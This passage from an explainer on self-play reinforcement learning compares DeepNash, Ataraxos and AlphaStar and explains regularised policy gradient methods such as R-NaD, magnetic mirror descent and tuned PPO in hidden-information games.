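where r₁ is the ordinary reward and η sets the strength of the penalty. Player 2 receives the negative of this amount, so the altered game is still zero-sum.

The second term makes an action less attractive the more often a player uses it compared with the reference. With η = 0.2, a player who chooses Rock 60% of the time when the reference probability is one-third loses 0.2 × log(1.8) ≈ 0.12 points each time they play it. Players get a bonus for playing an action they use less often than the reference, which encourages them to use it more.

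To see why this stops the cycling, let D measure the distance from the altered game's equilibrium π* to the current policy:

D = Σ_a π*(a) · log(π*(a) / π(a))

If there is no penalty and the steps are very small, D stays constant in rock-paper-scissors, so the strategy circles the equilibrium at a fixed distance. This matches the constant product of the three probabilities in the earlier example. With the penalty, the payoffs still push the strategy around the equilibrium, but the penalty pulls it inwards. D then falls at a rate of at least η · D, so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt), where t is training time.

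The altered game has a different equilibrium from the real one, which is why R-NaD has to keep replacing the reference. The double-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium play is 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors, shows how quickly this can work. The table starts from equal probabilities with η = 0.2 and solves each altered game exactly:

| References replaced | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability in the real game |
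|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 42.4% | 37.1% | 20.5% | 0.040 |
| 2 | 40.5% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 0.015 |
| 3 | 39.9% | 40.1% | 19.9% | 0.004 |

A larger η makes each stage settle faster, but keeps its solution closer to the old reference, so more stages are needed.

In Stratego, the second step can only be approximate. DeepNash's network estimated the values of positions from sampled games, and training replaced the reference on a schedule, without checking that the policy had fully settled. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect the method to be stable, but doesn't show how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium.

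### What DeepNash achieved

DeepNash trained for 7.21 million steps of 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games. That is about 190 times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its forty-day run.

DeepNash learned to vary its starting arrangements and to give up pieces for information. In one game against a human, it sacrificed a Major (7) and a Colonel (8), among other pieces, and in return located the opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors. It estimated its chance of winning at 70% despite having the weaker army, and it won. In another game, it used a Scout to chase a known Colonel, as if the Scout were the Marshal. The opponent brought up a Spy to ambush it and lost the Spy.

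These tactics came from self-play, but in matches the program also ruled out moves to which the network gave very low probabilities and used rules written by its designers to correct certain mistakes.

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs, including several winners of the computer world championship. Earlier programs had played no better than amateurs, so the games against people are a better test. In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked games against strong players on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and won 42 of them. This put it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings.

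Perolat and colleagues present this as mastery of the game. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and one of DeepNash's developers, expected it to do very well at a human world championship. But DeepNash never played in one, and its Gravon results came against a mixed group of opponents, two of whom still ranked above it. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, judge that training efforts costing millions of dollars had failed to reach the level of top humans. The Gravon results support calling DeepNash an expert, but they don't show how it would have done against a champion.

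Perolat and colleagues also describe DeepNash as very hard to exploit because its play converges to an equilibrium. A high win rate is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit, as the ring attack on KataGo showed.

### How Ataraxos trains

Ataraxos uses separate networks to arrange its own pieces at the start, choose moves, and guess the identities of the opponent's pieces. The arrangement and move networks learn through self-play, with a policy gradient method like the one that improved the original AlphaGo.

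The arrangement needs its own policy because a player chooses it before learning anything about the opponent, and it affects every later move. The arrangement also has to be random. A Flag in the corner behind three Bombs may be the safest arrangement against someone who doesn't expect it, but an opponent who knew that Ataraxos always used it would send Miners straight there.

Ordinary policy gradient training tends to cycle when information is hidden. Sokota and colleagues prevent this by limiting how far the policy moves in response to the latest games. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, says the changes in strategy are large early in training and small later. *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper on stabilising self-play, counts the Stratego programs among the successes of training that regularises the policy towards a target.

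Rock-paper-scissors shows why it helps to reduce the size of the changes. Take the multiplicative weights rule from the earlier example and add a pull towards equal probabilities:

x(a) ← x(a)^(1 − kα) · e^(k · v(a)) / Z

Here x(a) is the probability of move a, v(a) is its average payoff against the current strategy, k is the step size, α is the strength of the pull, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Near the equilibrium, each update multiplies the distance from it by √((1 − kα)² + k²/3).

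| Pull α | Step size k | Distance from equilibrium after each update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Grows by 15% |
| 1 | 1 | Shrinks by 42% |
| 0.1 | 1 | Grows by 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Shrinks by 1.3% |

A strong pull makes large steps stable but distorts the result. In the double-stakes game, a pull of strength 1 towards equal probabilities leaves the strategy with an exploitability of 0.23, compared with 0.04 for a pull of 0.2. A program can therefore make fast progress at first with large steps and a strong pull, but to get close to the true equilibrium it needs a weak pull, which is stable only with small steps. This is a toy version of the damping that Ataraxos applies to neural networks, which have millions of possible situations to learn.

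Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, while DeepNash played about 34 times as many. The games also took little computing time, because Gabriele Farina and Samuel Sokota wrote a simulator that runs millions of moves per second on graphics cards.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 of Google's AI chips for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, plus 4 GPUs for four days to train the guessing network |
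| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Guesses about hidden pieces | None | Separate network |
| Search during a game | None | Before each move |

The Ataraxos team estimated the figure for DeepNash themselves, at 2025 prices. If the estimate is right, DeepNash cost at least 375 times as much to train as Ataraxos. It played 34 times as many games, and each game cost at least 11 times as much. Some of the difference in cost per game comes from software and newer hardware, so it is not a measure of which program learns better from a game.

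### Guessing the hidden pieces

DeepMind had good reason to doubt that search could work in Stratego, because a program cannot list 10^33 arrangements. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, quotes Farina as saying that techniques developed for poker "definitely could not scale in this setting". Instead of listing every arrangement, Ataraxos uses its third network, the belief network, to sample likely ones.

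The belief network bases its guesses on how the pieces have moved. A piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that has crossed several squares in a single move must be a Scout. Other moves are only suggestive. Suppose an unknown piece is chasing Ataraxos's Colonel, and before the chase it was equally likely to be any of ten pieces. One of these is the Marshal, and the other nine would all lose to the Colonel. If the opponent chases with the Marshal 80% of the time and bluffs with each of the weaker pieces 5% of the time, the probability that the chaser is the Marshal is

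0.8 / (0.8 + 9 × 0.05) = 0.64

If the opponent bluffs twice as often, the probability falls to 0.47. The network's belief is therefore accurate only if its model of how the opponent plays is accurate.

The guesses about the hidden pieces must also be consistent, because the search needs whole arrangements that could actually have occurred. An army has only one Marshal and one Flag, but picking each piece's identity independently from separate probabilities could produce an army with three Marshals and no Flag.

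### Searching before each move

With the belief network in place, the search has three stages:

1. **Sample.** The belief network proposes a number of complete arrangements that fit the game so far.
2. **Play out.** In each one, the program tries its candidate moves and continues the game to see how they turn out.
3. **Adjust.** It averages the results for each move and shifts its policy towards the moves that did better.

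In the example with the Colonel, suppose Ataraxos can attack the chaser or retreat. Attacking is worth −0.5 if the chaser is the Marshal and +0.3 if it is a weaker piece, while retreating is worth −0.05 in either case. At a 64% chance of meeting the Marshal, the average value of attacking is

0.64 × (−0.5) + 0.36 × 0.3 ≈ −0.21

so retreating is better. Always retreating would make Ataraxos easy to bully with bluffs, however, so the search should not simply pick the best average. The last stage makes a single update to the trained policy, as Kubicek and colleagues describe it in their work on Battleship. If the network had given both moves 50% and the program used the penalised rule from the poker example with η = 0.1, it would now retreat 83% of the time. If the opponent bluffed twice as often, attacking would be worth about −0.08, and the program would retreat only 57% of the time.

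This procedure resembles the shortcut used in bridge and skat, but playing out a game with a trained policy avoids strategy fusion as long as the policy is given only the information the player would have. The policy must act the same way in every arrangement that looks the same to that player. A bluff can also still work in the simulated game, because the simulated opponent can't see the bluffer's hidden pieces.

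The search also improves on the trained policy without solving the rest of the game. It looks for a better current move and uses the network for later ones, so it needs much less computation than ReBeL's search. However, it has no gadget game to protect it if the opponent adapts to the search. If the belief network is wrong about the opponent's habits, the search can move the policy in the wrong direction, but the limit on the size of the update keeps such errors small.

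### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Ataraxos won 15 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, lost 1 and drew 4. The developers' archive of the games, AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, lists his four world championships, 15 Dutch championships and more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. George Franka, who has played in every world championship since 1997, calls him "the best Stratego player ever".

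Counting a draw as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85%, equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. With only twenty games, the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 170 to 600 points. But if the two had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have had only about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. Max Roelofs, a three-time world championship runner-up, says margins between top players are normally very thin because of the risks they have to take.

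Niemeijer also had the advantage that Ataraxos, unlike a human opponent, played the same strategy throughout. He knew that it would not adapt, so he could use each game to look for weaknesses to exploit in the next. De Boer considered this a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos could still be unpredictable, because it chooses its arrangements and moves at random from its policy, but Niemeijer could have learned which arrangements it favoured or how often it bluffed.

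Even so, 20 games are a weak test of exploitability compared with the long training used to attack KataGo. A human champion looks for weaknesses far more efficiently than an untrained network, but Niemeijer had to rely on his own judgement and play seriously from the start. His results suggest that Ataraxos has no weakness that a top player can find in 20 games, but a dedicated attacker might still find one.

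The match also involved only one human player. Sokota and colleagues also report a demonstration in which Ataraxos won 38 games and lost 2, so its strength was not limited to games with Niemeijer. Zewe, writing when *Nature* published the research in September 2026, reports that the system has also outperformed top human players at other strategic games with different rules. Together with the margin in the main match, these results are strong evidence that Ataraxos plays better than any human, though how much better is less certain.

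### How much of the gain came from search?

Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues could not arrange a match. DeepMind released code for R-NaD, but repeating the original training run would cost millions of dollars. DeepNash won 84% of its games against humans on Gravon and Ataraxos won 75% of its games against Niemeijer, but these results can't replace a direct match because Niemeijer was a much harder opponent than the typical Gravon player.

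Search is the most visible difference between the two programs, and there are two reasons to expect it to matter. AlphaGo Zero's search added about 2,100 Elo points to its trained network. Also, a Stratego network has to account for an enormous number of hidden arrangements in a single evaluation, while search can concentrate on those that fit the current game. But the gain in Go does not carry over directly, because AlphaGo Zero could search from the actual position, while Ataraxos has to guess the opponent's hidden pieces first.

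The programs also differ in how they update their policies and how they represent the game. A better training method alone could explain much of the improvement, especially since Ataraxos needed far fewer games. *EMAgnet* cites experiments in which PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, did better than R-NaD, so DeepNash might have played better with a different learning algorithm, even without search.

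Separating the effects of search and self-play training would require a match at full Stratego between Ataraxos and a copy of itself with the search turned off. Sokota and colleagues compared play with and without search in Barrage Stratego, a shorter version with eight pieces per side. Barrage has far fewer possible arrangements to guess and ends sooner, so their comparison doesn't show how much search helps in the full game. No published result shows how much of the victory over Niemeijer came from the search and how much from the self-play that trained the networks.

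## Do hidden-information games need special algorithms?

Ataraxos learned Stratego with a policy gradient method. Many researchers had expected such methods to cycle when information is hidden, so they took algorithms that provably reach an equilibrium in small games and replaced their tables with neural networks. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) is based on fictitious play, PSRO on the double oracle algorithm, and Deep CFR on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of these approaches. Fictitious play and double oracle have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each new best response. The most direct way to run CFR on sampled games weights each game by how unlikely its moves were, which makes the training signal very noisy in long games.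 All three algorithms also require extracting an average or a mixture of many policies.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum…*, studied a policy gradient method that needs neither averages nor best responses. At each decision, magnetic mirror descent (MMD) chooses as its next policy the π that maximises

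Σ_a π(a) · q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_t)

- q(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's current policy.
- ρ is a reference policy called the magnet, and α sets how strongly it pulls.
- π_t is the current policy, and η is the step size.
- KL measures how far the new policy departs from each of the other two.

The solution is

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(η · q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))

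If the magnet gives every action the same probability, this is the rule with a pull that we used in the Ataraxos example, where k = η/(1 + αη).

A game in which each player picks one number shows how the pull damps the circling. Anna chooses x and wants the product xy to be small, while Ben chooses y and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. In one plain gradient step, x changes by −ηy and y by +ηx. This step is at right angles to the line from (x, y) to the equilibrium, so by Pythagoras it multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), and the players spiral outwards. The pull towards a magnet at zero then divides both numbers by 1 + αη. With α = η = 0.2, the step adds about 2% to the distance and the pull removes about 4%, so the players spiral inwards. If η rises to 1 and α stays at 0.2, the step adds 41% and the pull removes only 17%, so they spiral outwards again.

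The general theorem has the same form. If η is at most α/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff, each update divides a measure of the distance from the end point by at least 1 + αη. In the example with α = η = 0.2, each update divides the squared distance by exactly 1.04, so 2% of it is left after 100 updates.

With a fixed uniform magnet, the end point is not a Nash equilibrium but a quantal response equilibrium. Each player maximises their average payoff plus α times the entropy of their policy,

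H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) · log π(a)

which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Players then favour good moves but still make some bad ones, which a best response can exploit. To get closer to a Nash equilibrium, a program can weaken the pull during training or let the magnet trail behind the current policy. In four small games, both versions did about as well as CFR or better, though an improved form called CFR+ did best.

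The researchers then trained neural networks on two larger games, versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe on nine cells in which players do not see each other's moves. They froze each agent after 10 million steps and trained an opponent to beat it. An exploitability of 1 means that the opponent won every game:

| Agent | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.74 | 0.78 |
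| PPO with default settings | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| NFSP | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| MMD | 0.20 | 0.15 |

PPO, the standard policy gradient method, was easier to exploit than random play. That is what the old view predicts.

### How close PPO comes to it

However, MMD in this experiment was itself a modified version of PPO. One form of PPO maximises

(average advantage) + α · H(π) − β · KL(π_old, π)

where the advantage of a move is how much better it does than the policy's average. MMD with a uniform magnet maximises

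(average advantage) + α · H(π) − β · KL(π, π_old)

with β = 1/η. The pull has become an entropy bonus because, with n actions, KL(π, ρ) equals log n − H(π) when ρ is uniform. The two formulas differ only in the direction of the last term. The more common form of PPO drops that term and instead stops rewarding a change once a move's probability has shifted by more than a set fraction, such as 10%.

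A difference this small seems unlikely to explain the gap between 0.20 and 1.00. The settings are a more likely explanation. Sokota and D'Orazio's team had tuned MMD's pull and step size, while PPO ran with its software's defaults, which include no entropy bonus.

### A test on five games

Rudolph and colleagues turned this into a hypothesis: with proper tuning, ordinary policy gradient methods do at least as well as neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. They tested it on games far larger than Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets:

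| Game | Information sets | First player's average result in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns raising a claim about all four dice until a player challenges the last claim. In the other games, a player who tries an occupied cell chooses again, except in the "abrupt" versions, where the player loses the turn.

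Earlier studies had mostly measured exploitability in tiny games or relied on matches between programs. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes it exactly:

1. **Convert.** The software turns each policy into a list of the probabilities of that player's own sequences of actions. This is about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree.
2. **Evaluate.** It holds one player's list fixed and calculates how much each of the other player's sequences would earn against it. It works out the payoffs as it needs them, because a full table would not fit in memory.
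3. **Respond.** Starting from the last decisions and working backwards, it picks the best action at each information set. The result is an exact best response.

If J is the first player's average result, the exploitability of a pair of policies is

½ · [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)]

where π₁′ and π₂′ range over all possible replies. The calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds on an ordinary computer.

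The researchers compared seven methods. For each method and game, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, running each combination three times for 10 million steps. They took starting values from public code and multiplied most of them by a random factor between 1/8 and 8. They then ran each of the best five combinations ten more times with new random seeds, so that the ranking would not depend on lucky early runs. In total, they did 7,000 runs, 5,250 for tuning and 1,750 for the final comparison.

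| Method | Type | Exploitability compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | Ordinary policy gradient | Lowest, and roughly equal |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with altered rewards | Sometimes close, usually higher |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Sometimes close, usually higher |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Mostly much higher |
| ESCHER | CFR | Much higher in every game |

PPG is a variant of PPO that trains its value estimates in separate phases. ESCHER is a version of CFR that avoids the noisy weighting. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

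PSRO's few successes came in Dark Hex, where it found an equilibrium in some runs under several combinations of settings. Dark Hex is the only one of the five games where the first player can always win without randomizing, so it does not test whether a method can learn to randomize.

The size of the entropy bonus seems to explain much of PPO's earlier failure. The policy gradient methods did best on average with a bonus of 0.05 to 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, found a similar effect in a four-player card game. A bonus of 0.05 raised PPO's win rate against three copies of a rule-based program from 37.1% to 43.5%, but a bonus of 0.1 lowered it to 39.7%. Each win rate comes from a single training run, so the differences are uncertain.

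The tuning may have favoured the policy gradient methods. Their entropy bonus started at 0.05, a value taken from the MMD study on two of the same games, while NFSP's settings started from values for the tiny game Leduc hold'em. ESCHER's starting values came from similar games, so it didn't have this disadvantage. Four of the researchers, including Samuel Sokota and Gabriele Farina, also helped develop Ataraxos. The team acknowledged that it had expected the special algorithms to do worse, and published its code and all its results so that others could check the tuning.

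They also tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of successors. Four of the five games are alike, and early experiments suggested that every method would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. They therefore do not claim to have shown that the hypothesis holds in general.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ordinary algorithm. PPO with a large entropy bonus does not need to compute best responses, averages or regrets, but the bonus is a form of regularisation, like the penalty in R-NaD. The study suggests that this bonus, already a standard setting in PPO, can control cycling well enough to compete with algorithms designed for the purpose. It does not refute the proofs that policies cycle when learning is unregularised.

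### What theory guarantees for policy gradients

Convergence proofs depend on how the policy is described. Many use the probabilities of a player's whole action sequences, as the exploitability software does. A neural network instead gives action probabilities at each decision, which is called a behavioural strategy. Average payoffs are linear in each player's sequence probabilities but not in the probabilities at each decision, because those are multiplied along a sequence. A proof that uses sequence probabilities therefore does not automatically apply to behavioural strategies.

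In games with several decisions, MMD is guaranteed to converge when it updates the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, with exact values and both players updating at once. Sokota and D'Orazio's team also applied the rule separately at each decision. This version converged in their tests, but they had no proof of convergence for it.

*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method approaches a regularised equilibrium through self-play in hidden-information games. "Best-iterate" means that at least one of the policies produced in training gets close, though it may not be the last. Fan and Farina summarise this line of work as showing that, with suitable regularisation, the time to get within ε of a Nash equilibrium grows polynomially with the number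 of game states. Kubicek and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Fivos Kalogiannis and Gabriele Farina that extends convergence guarantees to behavioural strategies.

Sources disagree about whether MMD has been proven to reach a true equilibrium rather than a regularised one. Kubicek and colleagues write that weakening the pull towards the magnet, or letting the magnet follow the policy, is known to lead to a Nash equilibrium for sequence probabilities. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses both R-NaD and MMD, reports that no such proof is known for MMD, although there is one for R-NaD.

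These guarantees apply only to two players with strictly opposed interests. Fan and Farina add that no general convergence theorem covers PPO with neural networks. A guarantee of running time polynomial in the number of states also has little practical use in a game as large as Stratego.

### Noisy estimates and hard exploration

Two papers from 2026 found weaknesses in PPO-style self-play that the entropy bonus does not solve. One concerns how PPO estimates a move's advantage. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), adds up the changes in expected result over the rest of the game:

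Â = Σ_k λ^k · [r_k + V(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)]

Here k counts the steps after the move, r_k is the reward at step k, V is the estimated value of a position, and λ sets the weight given to later changes.

In matching pennies, each player secretly chooses heads or tails. If the second player chooses at random, as equilibrium play requires, the first player wins half the time with heads, so choosing heads has an advantage of 0. But with λ = 1, GAE estimates that advantage as +1 or −1, depending on the second player's choice, even if V is perfectly accurate. These errors average out over many games, but they slow learning.

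Fan and Farina replace V(s_k) in later terms with Q(s_k, a_k), the value of the move that the player actually made. Once the second player's coin is known, the result is certain, so the estimate in the example is exactly 0. The network that supplies Q receives all the hidden information, but only during training, and the policy still receives only what a player would see. Their method, VRPO, had over 15% lower exploitability than tuned versions of PPO, PPG and MMD in three of the five games from the Rudolph study, and used about 5% more computation. If Q is inaccurate, however, the method replaces some of the noise with errors from the network.

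The other weakness is exploration. In small board and dice games, random play quickly reaches every kind of position, but in StarCraft a player may need hundreds of coordinated actions before a strategic choice matters. Lanier and colleagues imitated this difficulty by adding a walking task to two card games, Kuhn poker and four-card Goofspiel. To choose a card or a bet, the agent had to take the shortest route across a grid to the right square, or forfeit the game.

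When the square was 20 steps away in Goofspiel, ordinary PPO self-play learned essentially nothing, while agents that started some or all of their games from recorded positions kept improving. The recordings came from a script that walked correctly but chose its cards at random, so they contained no good card strategy to copy. In Goofspiel, starting every game from a recorded position worked better than starting half of them that way. The shift in equilibrium that Lanier and colleagues had warned of did not noticeably affect either card game.

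Neither result favours the older special algorithms. VRPO is still a policy gradient method, and recorded starts could in principle help NFSP or PSRO too.

### The case for special algorithms

The games Rudolph and colleagues used are small enough to solve, so they could measure exploitability exactly. In games of that size, a special algorithm does far better than PPO. One version of CFR in their software, which stores every decision in a table, had an exploitability of about 0.0004 in Phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.001 in Abrupt Dark Hex after 512 rounds. When the team checked its MMD code on the same games, the networks' exploitability was about 0.14 and 0.20 by an approximate measure. ESCHER's poor results are therefore evidence against only one neural version of CFR. The comparison also left out search, which the strongest poker programs combine with CFR.

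The small games also made tuning easier. The researchers chose each method's settings by measuring the exact exploitability of the resulting policies, and the results of the policy gradient methods depended heavily on the entropy bonus. Nobody can measure exact exploitability in full-size poker or Stratego. A developer who chose too small a bonus there might not notice the cycling, because each version could still beat the one before it. A convergence proof gives some reason to expect an algorithm to improve even when nobody can measure its progress.

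That reason is weaker when neural networks replace the tables, because the proofs for NFSP and PSRO require accurate best responses and those for CFR require accurate regrets. PSRO and ESCHER are based on algorithms with proofs, yet they were among the most exploitable programs in the study.

Regularised policy gradients can offer a guarantee of their own. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if the magnet stays fixed and has exploitability ε, the equilibrium of the regularised game has an exploitability of at most

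ε + ‖R‖ · √(4ε/η)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the payoffs and η is now the strength of the pull. With ‖R‖ = 1, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the limit is 0.64, which allows play to become much worse. The formula also requires the magnet's exploitability, which is just as hard to measure in a large game.

For very large games, the choice may depend on how much is hidden. In hold'em, a CFR search can consider every possible hand. Fan and Farina argue that CFR scales poorly to games such as Stratego and Dou Dizhu, a three-player Chinese card game, because they have far more hidden possibilities and last much longer. VRPO beat the previous best Dou Dizhu program after 55 hours of training on four GPUs. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, it beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb per hand without any search. ReBeL, which uses CFR and search, had beaten Slumbot by 45. Policy gradients have therefore come close to CFR's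 results even in poker, though the uncertainty is large and the two programs may have faced different versions of Slumbot.

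## Did StarCraft II need human games and a league of opponents?

In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players in StarCraft II. Ataraxos learned from self-play alone, but AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then trained in a league where some agents were trained only to exploit the others' weaknesses. In smaller games, well-tuned policy gradient methods have since done as well as population methods such as PSRO, so AlphaStar might have done as well with simpler training.

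### Why StarCraft II is hard to learn from scratch

Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Players start with a small base and a few workers, gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. They see only what their own units can see. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next, which gives about 10^26 possible choices for each action. The only reward comes at the end of the game.

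A game of Go ends with a winner even when both players move at random, so the first self-play games already contain useful examples. But two StarCraft players acting at random would rarely build an army, let alone destroy a base. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that proposed the game as a research challenge, reports that standard reinforcement learning agents could not learn to beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

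Exploration stays difficult after an agent has learned the basics. An agent that fights well with ground units will handle aircraft badly when it first tries them and lose more often, so training discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to use them. Vinyals and colleagues thought it highly improbable that random variation would produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and fight well with them.

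StarCraft strategies also beat one another in cycles. The slides *AIIDE2019 StarcraftAICompetition*, from a contest between programs for the older game StarCraft: Brood War, describe the basic cycle. An early attack beats a player who is spending on new bases, new bases beat spending on defences, and defences beat the early attack. In 2017 ten programs formed a single cycle in which each beat the next and the last beat the first. The 2019 contest had no real cycle, so whether cycles appear depends on the programs playing as well as on the game.

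### Learning from human games

DeepMind first trained a network to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The network also received a summary of each player's strategy, called z, which listed the first 20 units and buildings in order and everything the player had at some point in the game. Changing z let the same network imitate different strategies. Further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised its win rate against the "elite" built-in opponent from 87% to 96%. This imitation agent was already rated above 84% of ranked human players.

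A policy gradient method then improved the agent, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Human games continued to influence training in three ways:

- Every agent started with the weights of the imitation network.
- Training penalised an agent when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network.
- The main agents sometimes received an extra reward for following a strategy z taken from a random human game.

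The penalty kept the agent using human strategies long enough to improve them. It also resembles the pull in magnetic mirror descent, with human play as the magnet. It may therefore have reduced cycling too, although Vinyals and colleagues present it as a way to explore.

As in VRPO, the value network received the hidden information during training. In a test against fixed opponents, this raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%.

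### How the league worked

The league contained three types of agent, which differed mainly in which opponents they trained against. At intervals, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent.

| Type | Agents | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past players that cause it trouble | Never |
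| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Current main agents, or older versions of them if it wins too rarely | After every frozen copy |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All past players | After a quarter of its frozen copies |

A main exploiter trained until it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reached a time limit. It looked for weaknesses in the main agents, as the attacker did with KataGo, but it did so while they were still training, so they could learn from their losses. A league exploiter looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

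Fictitious play would choose all past players equally often, which wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats. AlphaStar instead chose opponent B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where x_B is the agent's current win rate against B, and the sum covers all candidates C. The usual choice was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so for a larger p. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. With p = 2 and three candidates, the probabilities are:

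| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Equal choice | Hardest opponents | Closest matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| B | 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Favouring hard opponents matters most when only one opponent has found a weakness in the agent. Suppose the agent beats 99 players 90% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. If all opponents are equally likely to be chosen, the exploiter appears in 1% of games, and the agent can almost ignore it. Under the rule with p = 2, it appears in 0.81 / (99 × 0.01 + 0.81) = 45% of games.

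Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI processors, so the league used 384 processors. Each agent played 16,000 games at a time, and the league grew to almost 900 players.

### Results against people

AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The final version played 30 games with each race:

| Race | Rating | Ranked players below it | Games won |
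|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 |

All three ratings were in the Grandmaster range. Vinyals and colleagues used the same formula to calculate a rating of 6,334 for Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player on the research team. AlphaStar was therefore close to professional level, but these games don't show that it was better than the best humans.

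### Which parts mattered?

Vinyals and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, in a simplified setting with one map and only Protoss against Protoss. On the scale used in these tests, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the built-in "very easy" opponent is rated 418.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
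| Adding the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| Adding rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

An agent trained without human games was worse than the easiest built-in opponent. Starting from the imitation network, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Most of the improvement came from also requiring the agent to stay close to human play.

However, these runs stopped after 10 billion steps, which takes a little over two days at the full system's training speed, compared with 44 days for the full run. The agent without human games also had no substitute for them, such as easier starting positions. The result shows that AlphaStar's method needed human games with this much training, but a different method or a much longer run might not.

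The choice of opponents had a smaller effect:

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same mixture plus main exploiters | 1,693 | Not given |
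| The same mixture plus both types of exploiter | 1,824 | Not given |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the mixture with past versions, but it forgot more. The 46% is an average over training, so at most points some older version beat the current one more than half the time. Training only against past versions prevented this but greatly slowed progress.

The exploiters added 284 rating points. That may overstate their general value, because the opponents used to calculate the ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full run, and an agent that had trained against league exploiters was better prepared for them. Exploiters also made up nine of the twelve agents in the full league and so used three-quarters of its processors. Vinyals and colleagues did not report how the main agents would have performed if they had been given that computing power instead.

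### Speed, camera limits and weaknesses

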